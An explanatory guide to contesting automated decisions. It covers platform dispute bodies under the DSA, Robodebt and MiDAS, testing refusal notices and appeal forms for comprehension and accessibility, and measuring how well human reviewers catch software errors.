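Participants valued an appeal about as much when the system's error rate was 30% as when it was 10%, with the two values within three points of each other. This suggests that they didn't value appeals mainly for correcting mistakes, since an appeal should then have mattered more when the system made more of them. Participants also only slightly preferred a human who decides after seeing the AI's suggestions to one who decides among applicants the AI has already let through, although only the first sees the people the AI would reject.

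Wang and colleagues think applicants may value an appeal partly as a sign of respect. Their experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers didn't tell participants how well the appeals worked, and someone who sees a 30% error rate may doubt that the employer's appeals are any better. The appeals in the experiment also required no time or effort from applicants, and nobody's real job depended on the choice.

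Still, the result is a reason not to judge an appeal process by how people feel about it. An agency that phones every appellant, listens for 20 minutes and upholds every refusal might well get better satisfaction scores than one that corrects 80% of its wrong refusals with a curt letter. Wang and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Folger, which found that having a say made people feel less unjustly treated even when it didn't improve the outcome. The phone calls do some good, but the agency needs a separate count of the errors it corrects.

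### When the outside reviewer can't see the evidence

If the agency upholds its refusal, the woman can go to a tribunal, which will need the same file. Social media users in the EU can go to one of nine dispute bodies certified under the Digital Services Act, including Appeals Centre Europe. In some of the Centre's cases, the platform hasn't handed over the evidence.

When the Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If the complaint is about a harmful post that is still online, the Centre can open the user's link instead. But when a platform has removed a post or suspended an account, often only the platform still has the evidence. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the Centre may issue a *default decision*, ruling for the user without examining the case. The Centre was already issuing default decisions by its first annual account, Appeals Centre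 Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025).

Appeals Centre Europe issued 7,378 default decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It makes these decisions in the user's favour when a platform doesn't send the content. It decided only 2,907 disputes on the merits, meaning after looking at the content, and overturned the platform in 1,714 of them, or 59%. Adding the default decisions would raise users' success rate to 88%, but that figure would mostly measure how often platforms failed to send the content.

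| Dispute about | Decisions | On the merits | Overturned on the merits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reported post left online | Over 3,200 | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| A removed post | Nearly 1,800 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| A suspended account | About 5,200 | Under 150 | 35% |

(The number of decisions on suspended accounts is roughly the total minus the other two rows.) The Centre almost never saw the evidence about suspensions, which can cut people off from their income as well as their contacts. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. When the Centre did see the evidence, it agreed with the platform about two-thirds of the time, so many of the people who won by default may have deserved their suspension. Nobody can work out how many, because the cases platforms choose to send may not be typical.

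A win by default may also have no effect, because the Centre's decisions aren't binding. The Centre doesn't get consistent information about whether platforms carry them out. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on complaints from three civil society groups about posts left online, and knows of only a handful that the platforms have acted on. Users write to the Centre every week to complain that the process has let them down.

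Cases can go well when the platform takes part. In March 2025, a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech. TikTok sent the Centre the post in May. The Centre found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok later reported that it had carried out the decision.

The Centre describes several reasons platforms give for not sending content. Some say they can't find the post that led to a suspension, although the user has supplied the details that the Centre and the platforms agreed would identify it. In other cases they claim Article 21 doesn't cover the repeated sharing of posts that may break the rules, which the Centre says is wrong. Sometimes they send only the user's profile text. YouTube sent nothing in the Centre's first reporting period. Black Belt News Network reported YouTube's reply that the Centre had not set up the privacy safeguards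 YouTube needed before sharing users' data. That concern is reasonable in principle. The two sides have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content under it. YouTube still maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments.

Other dispute bodies have had similar trouble. According to Eder and colleagues, User Rights, in Berlin, decided 66% of its disputes about restricted content on the basis of missing information. Some of them work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software, so both organizations benefit if platforms take disputes seriously. The final outcome matched User Rights' view in almost 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. In Walsroder Zeitung's *Tiktok kooperiert, Meta mauert* (2026), Raphael Kneer of User Rights says TikTok was surprisingly cooperative from the start. Since both companies are subject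 to the same law, the difference suggests that a platform can cooperate if it wants to.

User Rights also first sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms reversed their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases, though one platform did so in only about 2%. The rent agency could likewise reconsider a refusal when the claimant goes to the tribunal, because some refusals will look indefensible once a lawyer has to prepare the file.

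Making default decisions binding would give platforms a reason to send the evidence, but it could also restore thousands of accounts that belong to scammers or bullies. A fine for withholding content is probably the better penalty for platforms. The rent agency, however, holds the whole file, and a mistaken payment does limited harm. If it misses the tribunal's deadline for sending the file, it should pay the claimant until the tribunal decides.

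### An escalation ladder

A reviewer can settle most appeals alone, but some need more expertise, and some reveal a fault that the reviewer has no authority to fix. The rent agency could write down in advance who takes over these appeals and when.

| Step | Trigger | Owner | Time limit | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Any appeal that the documents can settle | The appeal reviewer | One month from the appeal | Result, reasons and a code for the cause |
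| Specialist | Conflicting documents, an unclear rule, or a result that would contradict written policy | A senior officer or lawyer | Five working days, within the same month | The question, the answer and who gave it |
| Outside body | The claimant challenges the result, or the agency misses its deadline | The appeals manager | Full file to the tribunal in ten working days | What the agency sent, the ruling and the date the agency acted on it |
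| Fault check | Three reversals with the same cause in a month, or one ruling against a rule | A quality officer who doesn't run the software | Ten working days | The sample, the errors and an estimate of how many people they affect |
| Suspension | Ten or more errors in a sample of 50, or legal advice that the rule is unlawful | A named director with no savings target | One working day | The order, the claims affected and the conditions for restarting |

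A reviewer can skip steps in an appeal. For example, if the woman faced eviction next week and her documents conflicted, the reviewer should call the specialist the same day.

The cause code connects individual appeals to the fault check. Suppose 40 of the 160 wrong refusals that reviewers correct in a month carry the code "one-off pay treated as regular". Reviewers catch 80% of the errors that reach them, and 40% of the people whom the agency wrongly refuses appeal. If both rates hold for this fault, the number of people it affects is:

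40 ÷ 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 125 a month

Reviewers help 40 of them, and the other 85 still get no rent support. Most of those 85 never appealed, and a better explanation may not lead them to. *Contestability on the Margins*, which draws on interviews in the United States and India, describes people who knew why an agency had turned them down but were afraid to challenge the decision or lacked the legal knowledge to do so. Because such people may not appeal, the agency has to find them itself.

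The trigger is deliberately low, at three reversals, because it only starts a check. The quality officer draws 50 refusals at random from those that rest on a single month's pay, whether or not the person appealed, and has someone read them. At 15 minutes each, this takes about 12 hours. If only the usual 5% of these refusals are wrong, the chance of finding ten or more errors is below one in 1,000, so a false alarm is very unlikely. If 30% are wrong, the sample will contain at least ten errors about 96% of the time.

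To avoid delaying payments to people who qualify, the director can suspend only the software's refusals on the faulty ground, send those claims to caseworkers and let approvals continue. The agency then has to reopen the old refusals without waiting for appeals. If the fault has lasted 18 months at the same rate, it has affected 2,250 people, and reviewers have helped 720 of them. The director could allow a restart once a new sample of 50 contains no more than five errors.

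Decisions by an outside body can reveal faults too. The Slovak group digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe hate speech, most of it in Slovak, that platforms had left online. The Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the cases it could review. One reversal could be a moderator's mistake, but this many suggest that moderation doesn't work properly in Slovak. The Centre leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions, so someone else has to draw that conclusion. Hughes (2026), who runs the Centre, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that revealing such patterns is one reason the decisions matter even though they aren't binding. He has an interest in this view, but the digiQ cases support it.

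### Robodebt and MiDAS

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, people won appeals for more than two years without stopping the software. The scheme averaged a person's annual income over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If she had claimed benefits while out of work, the software calculated that she owed them back. The rent agency's software makes a similar mistake.

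In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income did not prove that a person owed a debt. Other claimants won on similar grounds. According to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government complied with each ruling but neither appealed nor changed the scheme. First-level rulings stayed private, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't cite them. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal, which published its decisions.

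Outside scrutiny didn't stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated it in 2017, but the Royal Commission later found that the departments responsible had misled the Ombudsman's office. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. It also dropped the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, but her case went ahead. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and days later it consented to Federal Court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid.

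That was 32 months after Carney's ruling. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Under the rent agency's ladder, Carney's ruling would have triggered a fault check in March 2017. But a ladder depends on the people who run it acting in good faith, and government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful.

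From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court described claimants' allegations that the software spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole period, although she had worked for only part of it, and sent her an online questionnaire when the result didn't match her claim. If she didn't answer within ten days, it treated her as a fraudster. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits, so some learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

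An appeal could overturn one person's fraud finding, but it didn't stop the software from making more. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, four months after claimants sued it in federal court. When it later reviewed 22,427 of these findings, it concluded that 93% were wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 50 would have contained about 46 errors, so an official could have discovered the fault in the first month with a day or two of checking.

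## Testing notices and appeal forms for comprehension and accessibility

Some claimants in Michigan didn't see their fraud questionnaires until it was too late. Officials rarely notice a problem like that themselves, because they know where everything is and what it means. The rent agency's staff may also miss faults in their improved notice and appeal form, so they should test both on people who don't work there.

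### The order of the work

1. List what a claimant has to do, such as recognising the refusal, finding the June figure, appealing by 14 August and adding a payslip.
2. Recruit people like those who receive the notice.
3. Check the notice and form against accessibility standards, and fix the faults.
4. Watch people use both, without helping them.
5. Measure how many people understand the notice and how many complete each task.
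6. Revise the notice and form, and test them again on new people.

The standards check comes before the sessions so that participants don't lose time to faults that a free program could have found quickly. The last step needs new participants because anyone who saw the first version already knows the answers.

If the agency recruits only people who appealed, it will miss everyone who gave up on the notice or the form. It should also look for people who didn't appeal, and include some who are older, disabled, not fluent in English or able to get online only by phone.

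Participants can read about an invented claimant so that nobody has to reveal their own finances, but they then have less at stake. *Notice Improvement Guidance*, from FNS, the US agency that runs food assistance, describes people who receive such notices as being under great stress. Test participants will probably understand more than someone reading about her own rent. The guide also mentions that automated systems limit a notice's tone and appearance, so an agency should test the letter its system prints rather than a neater mock-up.

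### What readability formulas count

A writer can run a notice through a readability formula before involving anyone else. One of the best known, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The text of the poor rent notice shown earlier has 58 words, 5 sentences and about 100 syllables, which gives a grade of about 9. A writer could lower the grade like this:

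> You can't get this help. Your pay is too high. We may use a tool to check it. You can ask us to look at it once more, but not if you are late.

This version has 4 sentences and 34 words, all of one syllable:

0.39 × 8.5 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 = −0.5

By this measure, a preschool child could read it, but the woman would still not learn the June figure, the income limit or the deadline from it.

The readability formula measures only the length of words and sentences. It scores "arrears" and "money" as equally easy because both have two syllables, and shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score. Some other formulas check words against a list of common ones, but neither kind can detect a missing fact. A high grade is a useful warning that the sentences or words are too long, but a notice with a low grade still needs testing with readers.

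### Asking people what a notice means

In *open recall*, the reader hands the notice back and says what she remembers. This shows what stands out, but not what she could find with the notice in front of her. A claimant who forgets the deadline can check the letter.

One way to test comprehension is to have readers explain the notice in their own words while they can still see it. A reader who repeats "We used your June pay as your regular monthly pay" may not understand it, but one who says "They think Sam earns that much every month" does. These answers take the longest to mark, and some people understand more than they can put into words.

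A *scenario question* asks the reader to apply the notice to a situation, as in "Can this person still appeal?" This type of question is closest to what a claimant has to do. But about half of the people who guess on a yes-or-no question will be right, so the tester should always ask why they chose their answer. Recall questions have to come first, because the other questions reveal some of the notice's contents.

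GAO, which audits US government bodies for Congress, found benefit letters that left out the reason for writing, the basis for the decision, its financial effect or what the person could do about it (*Longstanding Problems in SSA's Letters to the Public Need to Be Fixed*, 2000). The report is old, but these omissions suggest what to ask about. The questions below cover all four points for the improved rent notice and add one about who made the decision.

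| Question | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Without looking at the notice, what did the agency decide, and what does that change for Sam? | It won't help with the rent. Sam's other benefits stay the same. | "They're still looking into it", or the decision without its effect |
| 2. Why did the agency refuse? Explain it as you would to a friend. | It treated June's £3,900 as Sam's normal monthly pay, which is over the limit. | "Sam earns too much" |
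| 3. Today is 10 August, and Sam's employer hasn't sent the payslip. Can Sam still appeal? Why? | Yes. The deadline is 14 August, and the payslip can follow. | "No, not without the payslip", or "yes" without a reason |
| 4. In June, £2,600 of Sam's pay was back pay. What should Sam do? | Appeal and mention the back pay. | "Wait until the pay goes down and apply again" |
| 5. Who has checked the claim so far, and who will check it if Sam appeals? | Only software so far. A member of staff will look at the appeal. | "A caseworker" for the first part |

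The marking rule for question 2 is strict because a reader who thinks Sam simply earns too much has no reason to appeal. For question 3, the tester could give half the participants the date 20 August instead. By then Sam has missed the deadline and would have to ask whether the agency accepts late appeals, so participants who answer yes to every question won't raise the score.

Two people should mark the answers separately, without knowing which version of the notice each participant saw. They should report the result for each question, because an average of 80% on five questions could mean that everyone answered four correctly and nobody knew that the claimant could still appeal. The tester should also record how sure participants are of their answers, since a claimant who is certain that the deadline has passed won't phone to check.

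### How much 80 out of 100 proves

Suppose 80 of 100 participants answer question 3 correctly. Another 100 people might do somewhat better or worse by chance. A simple way to estimate the range starts by adding two right answers and two wrong ones to the results, which makes the method more reliable for small samples:

share = 82 ÷ 104 = 78.8%

margin = 1.96 × √(0.788 × 0.212 ÷ 104) = 7.8 percentage points

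The 95% interval therefore runs from about 71% to 87%. If the participants resemble the agency's claimants, between 1,300 and 2,900 of the 10,000 people it refuses each month would misunderstand this point. The interval accounts only for chance, so it would not correct the bias if the agency had tested university students instead of claimants.

Comparing two notices takes more readers than testing one. If 70 of 100 readers understand the old notice and 80 of another 100 understand the new one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the new notice may be no better. The agency would need about 290 readers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 70% to 80%. It would need nearly 1,500 for each version to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65%.

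### Two agencies that tested their letters

Nevada's unemployment department worked with a behavioural research company on the letter that tells applicants whether they qualify. Behavioral Insights Team's *Helping governments communicate more effectively* (2024) describes three new versions. The first used plain language, the second added design features, and the third also had a friendlier tone. The company randomly assigned 2,009 people, chosen to resemble Nevada's claimants, to read the original or one of the new letters online and answer questions about it.

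All three new letters improved comprehension by similar amounts. The plain-language version did best, raising comprehension by nearly 5 percentage points, so the design features and friendly tone added nothing measurable. The Behavioral Insights Team calls the improvement significant but doesn't give the starting level, so it's unclear whether most readers understood the old letter or the new one. In separate sessions, 16 people in Las Vegas thought aloud while they read two of the new letters. They found clear headings, bullet points and bold type helpful.

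The company suggests that better comprehension could reduce phone calls by 12,500 a year. That figure is simply 5% of the roughly 250,000 calls the department received in 2022. Nobody compared call numbers before and after the change, and many people presumably phone about something other than the letter.

Even a small rise in comprehension can be worthwhile. If the share of readers who understand that they can appeal rose from 50% to 55% at the neighbouring agency described earlier, reviewers would correct 66 wrong refusals a month instead of 60.

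The company also asked 2,250 people to find three kinds of information from the department's homepage. By a measure that combined success with speed, people did five times better with the most modern version than with the original. But only 27% of people using the most modern version found all three, compared with 2% using the original. An agency that reported only the fivefold gain would hide that most people still failed to find everything they were asked to find.

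Social Security Scotland, a benefits agency, used smaller tests to find problems in its letter. In the first five seconds after opening it, clients noticed a bright pink box with the words "Notice of determination", the logo and the address, but not much else (Waterfield, 2026, *Moving beyond clear and simple to reach overwhelmed users*).

Her team tested two new versions with clients. One kept roughly the old structure and repeated payment figures, phone numbers and headings. Readers flicked back and forth to compare the repeated details, lost their place and dropped pages. The other was shorter and put the most important information on the first page, and people found the main points faster.

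Policy and legal staff said the pink box was there to make sure clients knew this was their decision letter. The final version replaces the box with a large headline giving the decision and a sentence underneath identifying the letter as the formal notice. Everyone who tested it recognised the decision immediately. Waterfield doesn't report how many people tested it or how many understood the old letter, so her account is better evidence for the method than for the size of the improvement.

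### Which accessibility rules apply

A blind claimant can't use even a clear form if it doesn't work with a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud. The main technical rules on accessibility are the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. They consist of testable criteria at three levels, A, AA and AAA, and laws usually require the first two. According to W3C's *What's New in WCAG 2.2*, the current version dates from 5 October 2023 and added nine criteria. W3C is drafting version 3 and expects to finish it in a few more years, according to its *WCAG 3 Introduction*.

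European law relies on a standard called EN 301 549, which adopts the WCAG criteria and also covers software, documents and machines. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) reports that a new version, 4.1.1, came out on 2 September 2026 and replaces WCAG 2.1 with 2.2. It takes legal effect when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which the authority expected to happen on 16 December 2026. The 2021 version applies until then. Organisations that meet the standard can presume that they comply with two laws:

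- The Web Accessibility Directive covers public bodies' websites and apps, including the rent agency's appeal form if the agency were in the EU.
- The European Accessibility Act covers certain products and consumer services. The text on EUR-Lex includes consumer credit and online sales from 28 June 2025.

In the UK, WCAG 2.2 became part of the legal requirement in October 2024, according to Somerset Council.

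A bank that refuses a consumer loan therefore has duties under the Accessibility Act. The Act does not list benefits, recruitment or social media, although a platform that sells subscriptions may count as an online seller for that part of its business. It exempts service companies with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

Banks must also keep their information at or below level B2, which is upper intermediate on the European scale for language learners. The scale describes what people can do in a language, so a bank can't prove that a letter is at or below B2 by counting syllables. Testing the letter on people who read at that level would be better evidence.

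An organisation can follow all these rules and still exclude some people. Corpowid's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 2.2* reproduces W3C's warning that the guidelines won't address every need of people with disabilities.

### Going through the appeal form

| Part of the form | A typical fault | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard use | A chat banner covers the button the user has reached | Put the mouse away and complete an appeal |
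| Screen reader | A new panel opens, but the screen reader stays on the old page | Complete an appeal with the display switched off |
| Error messages | A red outline is the only sign of a mistake | Enter a wrong date and see whether a message explains how to fix it |
| Time limits | The session ends while the claimant looks for her payslip | Leave the form for half an hour |
| Identity checks | The claimant has to copy a code or solve a puzzle | Try to get in without doing either |
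| Document upload | Users have to drag the file, and nothing confirms that it arrived | Attach a photo using only the keyboard, then from a phone |
| Translation | "Back pay" becomes "repayment" | Ask the comprehension questions in that language |
| Cognitive load | The form asks for the same number twice | Count what the claimant has to remember between screens |

The newest WCAG criteria cover several of these faults. A banner must not completely hide the item a keyboard user has reached, and users must have an alternative to dragging. Buttons must measure at least 24 by 24 pixels or have enough space around them. W3C gives the example of a retiree with a hand tremor who hits "Cancel" instead of "Submit" and has to start again. Help that appears on several pages must be in the same place on each, and a form generally can't make people retype what they already entered.

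Identity checks are harder to get right. Under WCAG 2.2, signing in mustn't require people to remember a password, solve a puzzle or copy a code, unless they have another way to sign in or a tool to help them, such as a password manager. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8*, a draft explanation of this rule, describes memorising or copying a code as a very high or impossible burden for people with certain cognitive disabilities.

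The code printed on the rent notice lets claimants open the form without a password, but having to type it in creates another barrier. The agency could print a QR code beside it that opens the form with the printed code already filled in. It would still need the phone line for people who can't scan the QR code.

### Reporting and blocking on Facebook and X

Hosamane, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *I thought it was my mistake, but it's really the design*, watched 15 people with impaired vision use Facebook or X on their own iPhones. The participants lived in New Jersey and were between 21 and 81 years old. Thirteen were blind or could perceive little more than light, and most had years of experience with VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader. In sessions that lasted two to three hours, the researchers asked them to:

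- report a hateful post;
- report a group for spam;
- block a user;
- unblock the same user later;
- change who could see a post;
- reduce the amount of sensitive content they saw.

When someone chose to report a post on Facebook, a panel opened at the bottom of the screen, but the screen reader VoiceOver didn't move to it and announced only "Dim background". Eight of the nine Facebook participants ran into this at least once (the ninth used a magnifier). Some kept tapping the background, and a few had to start the task again.

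On X, VoiceOver didn't confirm which category of complaint a person had selected. One man chose the wrong category, couldn't find a way back and had to start again. After another man sent his report, VoiceOver skipped the options to mute or block the offender and went to "Done", so he left without knowing those options existed.

Many participants couldn't find the tools. Eleven of the 15 looked for the block command in the post's menu and were surprised not to see it there. (X has one, but inside a second menu.) Nine failed to find the settings for unblocking someone or filtering content. Searching Facebook's settings for "unblock" returned no results, because the search recognised only "block".

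Participants liked hearing "1 of 5" as they moved through a list, and hearing a message that their report had arrived. Several wanted the same kind of count for the steps of the form, because not everyone understood from X's "33%" that they were a third of the way through.

None of the tasks was an appeal, but an appeal form also has menus, categories and several screens. Meta could repeat the study when it adds the text box and attachments it has promised. The sample was small, and everyone used the same make of phone. Hosamane and colleagues had no sighted comparison group, and sighted people might also have had trouble finding some of the settings. The platforms may have changed since the sessions ended in April 2025.

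The quotation in the study's title comes from a participant who blamed himself before realising that the design was at fault. People who blame themselves for a problem are unlikely to complain about it, so an agency that receives no complaints shouldn't conclude that its form works.

### What scans, experts and users miss

| Kind of check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | Boxes without labels, faint text, missing image descriptions | Labels and descriptions that make no sense |
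| Expert check | An illogical order, unhelpful error messages, dragging with no alternative | Ways in which real users misread the form or give up |
| Test with disabled users | Whether people can finish, and where they get stuck | Faults on screens they don't visit, and barriers for people with other disabilities |

A scan for missing labels would probably have passed Facebook's three-dot menu icon, because the icon always had a label. But VoiceOver read it as "Group tools" in a group, "See more" on someone's profile and "More options" beside a post. Hosamane and colleagues found that participants had to learn that all three names referred to the same kind of menu. Scans can also miss problems with contrast. Apple's checking tool can't measure the colours of such icons, so the researchers sampled them by hand from screenshots. On five of Facebook's six default group photos, the icon had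 less than the required contrast.

An expert can work through the whole form with a keyboard and a screen reader. W3C's *Current Work* lists a new edition of its evaluation method, published on 23 July 2026. The Luxembourg government's *Accessibility frameworks* (2026) says that people who evaluate PDFs under its method no longer need a screen reader and instead use Acrobat Reader and a checking program. This should make it easier to check large numbers of documents, but if the rent agency sends its notice as a PDF, someone should still listen to it. If the pay figures were in a badly built table, a screen reader might read out three months and then three amounts, and the listener could easily miss how unusual June was.

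Disabled users can show whether the form works for them, but a group of five or ten can't represent everyone. A form that blind participants complete easily may still be too hard for a deaf claimant whose first language is a sign language, or for a claimant who can't hold a phone steady enough to photograph a payslip.

### Reviewers who use assistive technology

The caseworker who reads the woman's file may use a screen reader himself. If his screen shows a refusal only as a red box, or marks the relevant line of a payslip only with yellow highlighting, he will miss information that his colleagues can see. The screen should also identify the refusal and the relevant line in text, and let him move between the evidence and the decision by keyboard.

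A claimant's photo of a payslip is harder to make accessible to a blind reviewer. Software can turn the picture into text, but if it misreads £3,900 as £3,000, he has no way to notice. A colleague should routinely confirm the figures that decide the claim. The same problem can make a seeded case, which tests reviewers with a planted error, unfair. If the error appears only in an image, a blind reviewer will miss it because of a fault in the screen rather than in his judgement.

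If poor software lengthens a caseworker's review of each file from 15 minutes to 20, he can read only 420 files in 140 hours instead of 560. If the agency expects 560 from everyone, he will have to skim. The agency should improve the software and, until it does, base his caseload on how long a careful review takes him.

The agency can best prevent these problems before it buys the software. The European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* explains that organisations can use EN 301 549 to specify what they want from a supplier. Before signing the contract, the agency should also have a caseworker who uses assistive technology decide a few test files on the system.

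### What a small organisation can afford

A charity that turns down 40 grant applications a month can't recruit 2,009 people. It also can't easily spare staff for a long project or pay an accessibility consultant for every change to its form. But it can find serious faults without measuring them precisely. If a fault trips up one person in three, a test with five people has an 87% chance of revealing it at least once:

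1 − (2 ÷ 3)⁵ = 0.87

A test with five people would reveal a fault that affects one person in ten only 41% of the time. Testing five more people after the first round of changes would raise the chance to 65%. Each round might take a day of preparation, half a day of sessions and a day of revision, plus a payment to each participant.

Recruiting participants may be the hardest part of testing. Hosamane and colleagues failed to recruit anyone through online adverts or by approaching local organisations and universities. They found their 15 participants through a community mailing list and word of mouth. A charity that already works with disabled people may find recruitment easier.

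The charity can also use existing guidance and templates. WebAIM's *WCAG 2 Checklist* puts the official criteria into simpler language, and the US Department of Labor has worked with Rhode Island on plain-language notices of decision, overpayment and appeal. A borrowed template still needs testing, because the charity's rules and applicants are different. One employee can check in a few minutes whether the form can be completed without a mouse.

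The objection about cost is still partly valid. A test with five people can't show that a new letter raised comprehension by 5 points, and one blind participant can't represent all blind applicants. If the charity buys its form from a company with hundreds of customers, that company can more easily pay for a larger test. The charity should ask the company who took part and which tasks they couldn't complete. It should also print the phone number of someone who can take an appeal, for applicants who run into a fault that none of the tests found.

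## Measuring whether reviewers correct wrong decisions

Suppose the rent agency hires enough caseworkers to review all 10,000 refusals before they take effect, and they override 200. Two very different teams could produce this 2% override rate, so it doesn't prove that the caseworkers think for themselves or that the software is nearly always right.

Team A corrects 150 of the 500 wrong refusals, but also grants 50 claims that the software had rightly refused. Team B doesn't read the files and overrides 200 refusals at random. Since one refusal in 20 is wrong, about 10 of its overrides correct an error and the other 190 or so are false overrides.

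| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong refusals corrected, out of 500 | 150 | 10 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 2% |
| False overrides, out of 9,500 right refusals | 50 | 190 |
| False-override rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 75% | 5% |

The figure in the last row is the easiest to measure. A senior officer could recheck all 200 overrides in about 50 hours and would soon see that Team B is guessing. But she would learn nothing about the 350 wrong refusals that Team A upheld.

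### Separating skill from caution

Team A's catch rate of 30% could mean that its caseworkers rarely recognise an error, or that they often suspect one but override only when they are sure. *Signal detection theory* separates these two explanations. It assumes that each file arouses some level of suspicion in the reviewer, and that the reviewer overrides the decision when the level passes a threshold. It also assumes that wrong refusals arouse more suspicion on average than correct ones, though the levels for the two groups overlap.

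The theory's measure of sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false-override rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 2.3% becomes about −2. For Team A:

d' = z(30%) − z(0.53%) = −0.52 + 2.56 = 2.0

Team B's two rates are equal, so its d' is 0, which means the team can't tell a wrong refusal from a right one. The agency's appeal reviewers, who have the advantage of hearing from the claimant, correct 80% of the wrong refusals they see and reverse 1.25% of the right ones, which gives them a d' of 3.1.

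The agency can use d' to predict what would happen if it told Team A to override more readily. The team's skill would stay the same and only its threshold would move:

| Catch rate | Wrong refusals corrected | False overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 150 | 50 |
| 50% | 250 | About 200 |
| 80% | 400 | About 1,100 |

The first 100 extra corrections would add about 150 false overrides, and the next 150 corrections would add about 900. To correct 400 errors without so many false overrides, the agency would have to raise d', for instance by showing caseworkers the payslips.

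The calculation assumes two bell curves of the same width. This assumption may not hold for rent claims, where caseworkers can easily see back pay if they open the payslip but can't see it otherwise. The agency should therefore report both rates alongside d'.

### Planting cases with known errors

Officers could estimate the catch rate by rechecking files at random, but they would have to spend 250 hours reading about 1,000 files to find 50 errors. If the agency instead plants 50 cases with known errors, caseworkers spend 12.5 hours reviewing them, though somebody also has to prepare the files.

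Suppose the team catches 15 of the 50 seeded cases. By the method used earlier for comprehension tests, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from about 19% to 44%. If the seeded cases resemble the 500 real errors, the team is correcting between 95 and 220 of them. The interval rules out a catch rate of 80%, but it is too wide to show whether last month's training helped. Four months at the same rate, with 60 of 200 caught, would narrow it to 24–37%.

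The best source of realistic test cases is old refusals that the agency has since found to be wrong, with new names and dates. The mix of faults should match what appeals and random checks have found. Small details can reveal that a case is a test, such as a reference number out of sequence or an employer who doesn't exist. If caseworkers normally phone employers, someone has to be available to answer as the employer. These cases test only for faults the agency already knows about, so the team's catch rate for unfamiliar faults is probably lower.

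Staff should know that the agency plants test cases, but not which ones or when. Telling them is fairer than letting them find out, and it does little harm to the measurement as long as planted cases stay rare. Once the agency has shown caseworkers the answer to a planted case, it should replace that case, because they will talk about it.

People miss more errors when errors are rare, so it matters how often wrong decisions occur. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

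Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

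The size of the effect may differ for benefit claims, because reading one is not a visual search. But the 20-file competence test described earlier, in which half the refusals are wrong, will probably overstate how well a caseworker catches wrong refusals in normal work, for the same reason. Adding 50 seeded cases to 10,000 refusals would raise the share of errors only from 5% to about 5.5%. Adding 1,000 would make the team more alert than usual, so the agency would not be measuring its normal performance.

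Seeded cases are a poor way to judge individual caseworkers. If 17 caseworkers share 50 seeded cases a month, each gets about three, and someone who misses two of them may simply have been unlucky. The agency should tell caseworkers soon afterwards which errors they missed, use the results to choose training topics, and look at individual records only after many months.

A seeded case should never use a real claimant's file, because a missed error could deprive her of money she needs for rent. The software has to block any letter or payment in a seeded case and exclude the case from the agency's published figures. It should also keep the caseworker's decision out of the data used to retrain the model, since the invented cases could introduce new errors.

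The ICO's audit toolkit includes something similar as an option, "mystery shopping exercises" in which reviewers who disagree with the AI are given deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether they stand by their judgement. As worded, the exercise would never test a caseworker who always agrees with the software, and that is the caseworker an agency should worry about most. The ICO also expects a log of overrides with reasons. Team B could fill in such a log, so somebody has to compare the reasons with the files.

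### What successful appeals prove

Another agency also refuses 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrongly, but only 200 people appeal. Its reviewers reverse 60 refusals, all correctly, which gives an overturn rate of 30%. Applying that rate to all 10,000 refusals would suggest that 3,000 were wrong, six times the true number. The reversals establish only that at least 60 refusals, or 0.6%, were wrong, when the true rate is 5%.

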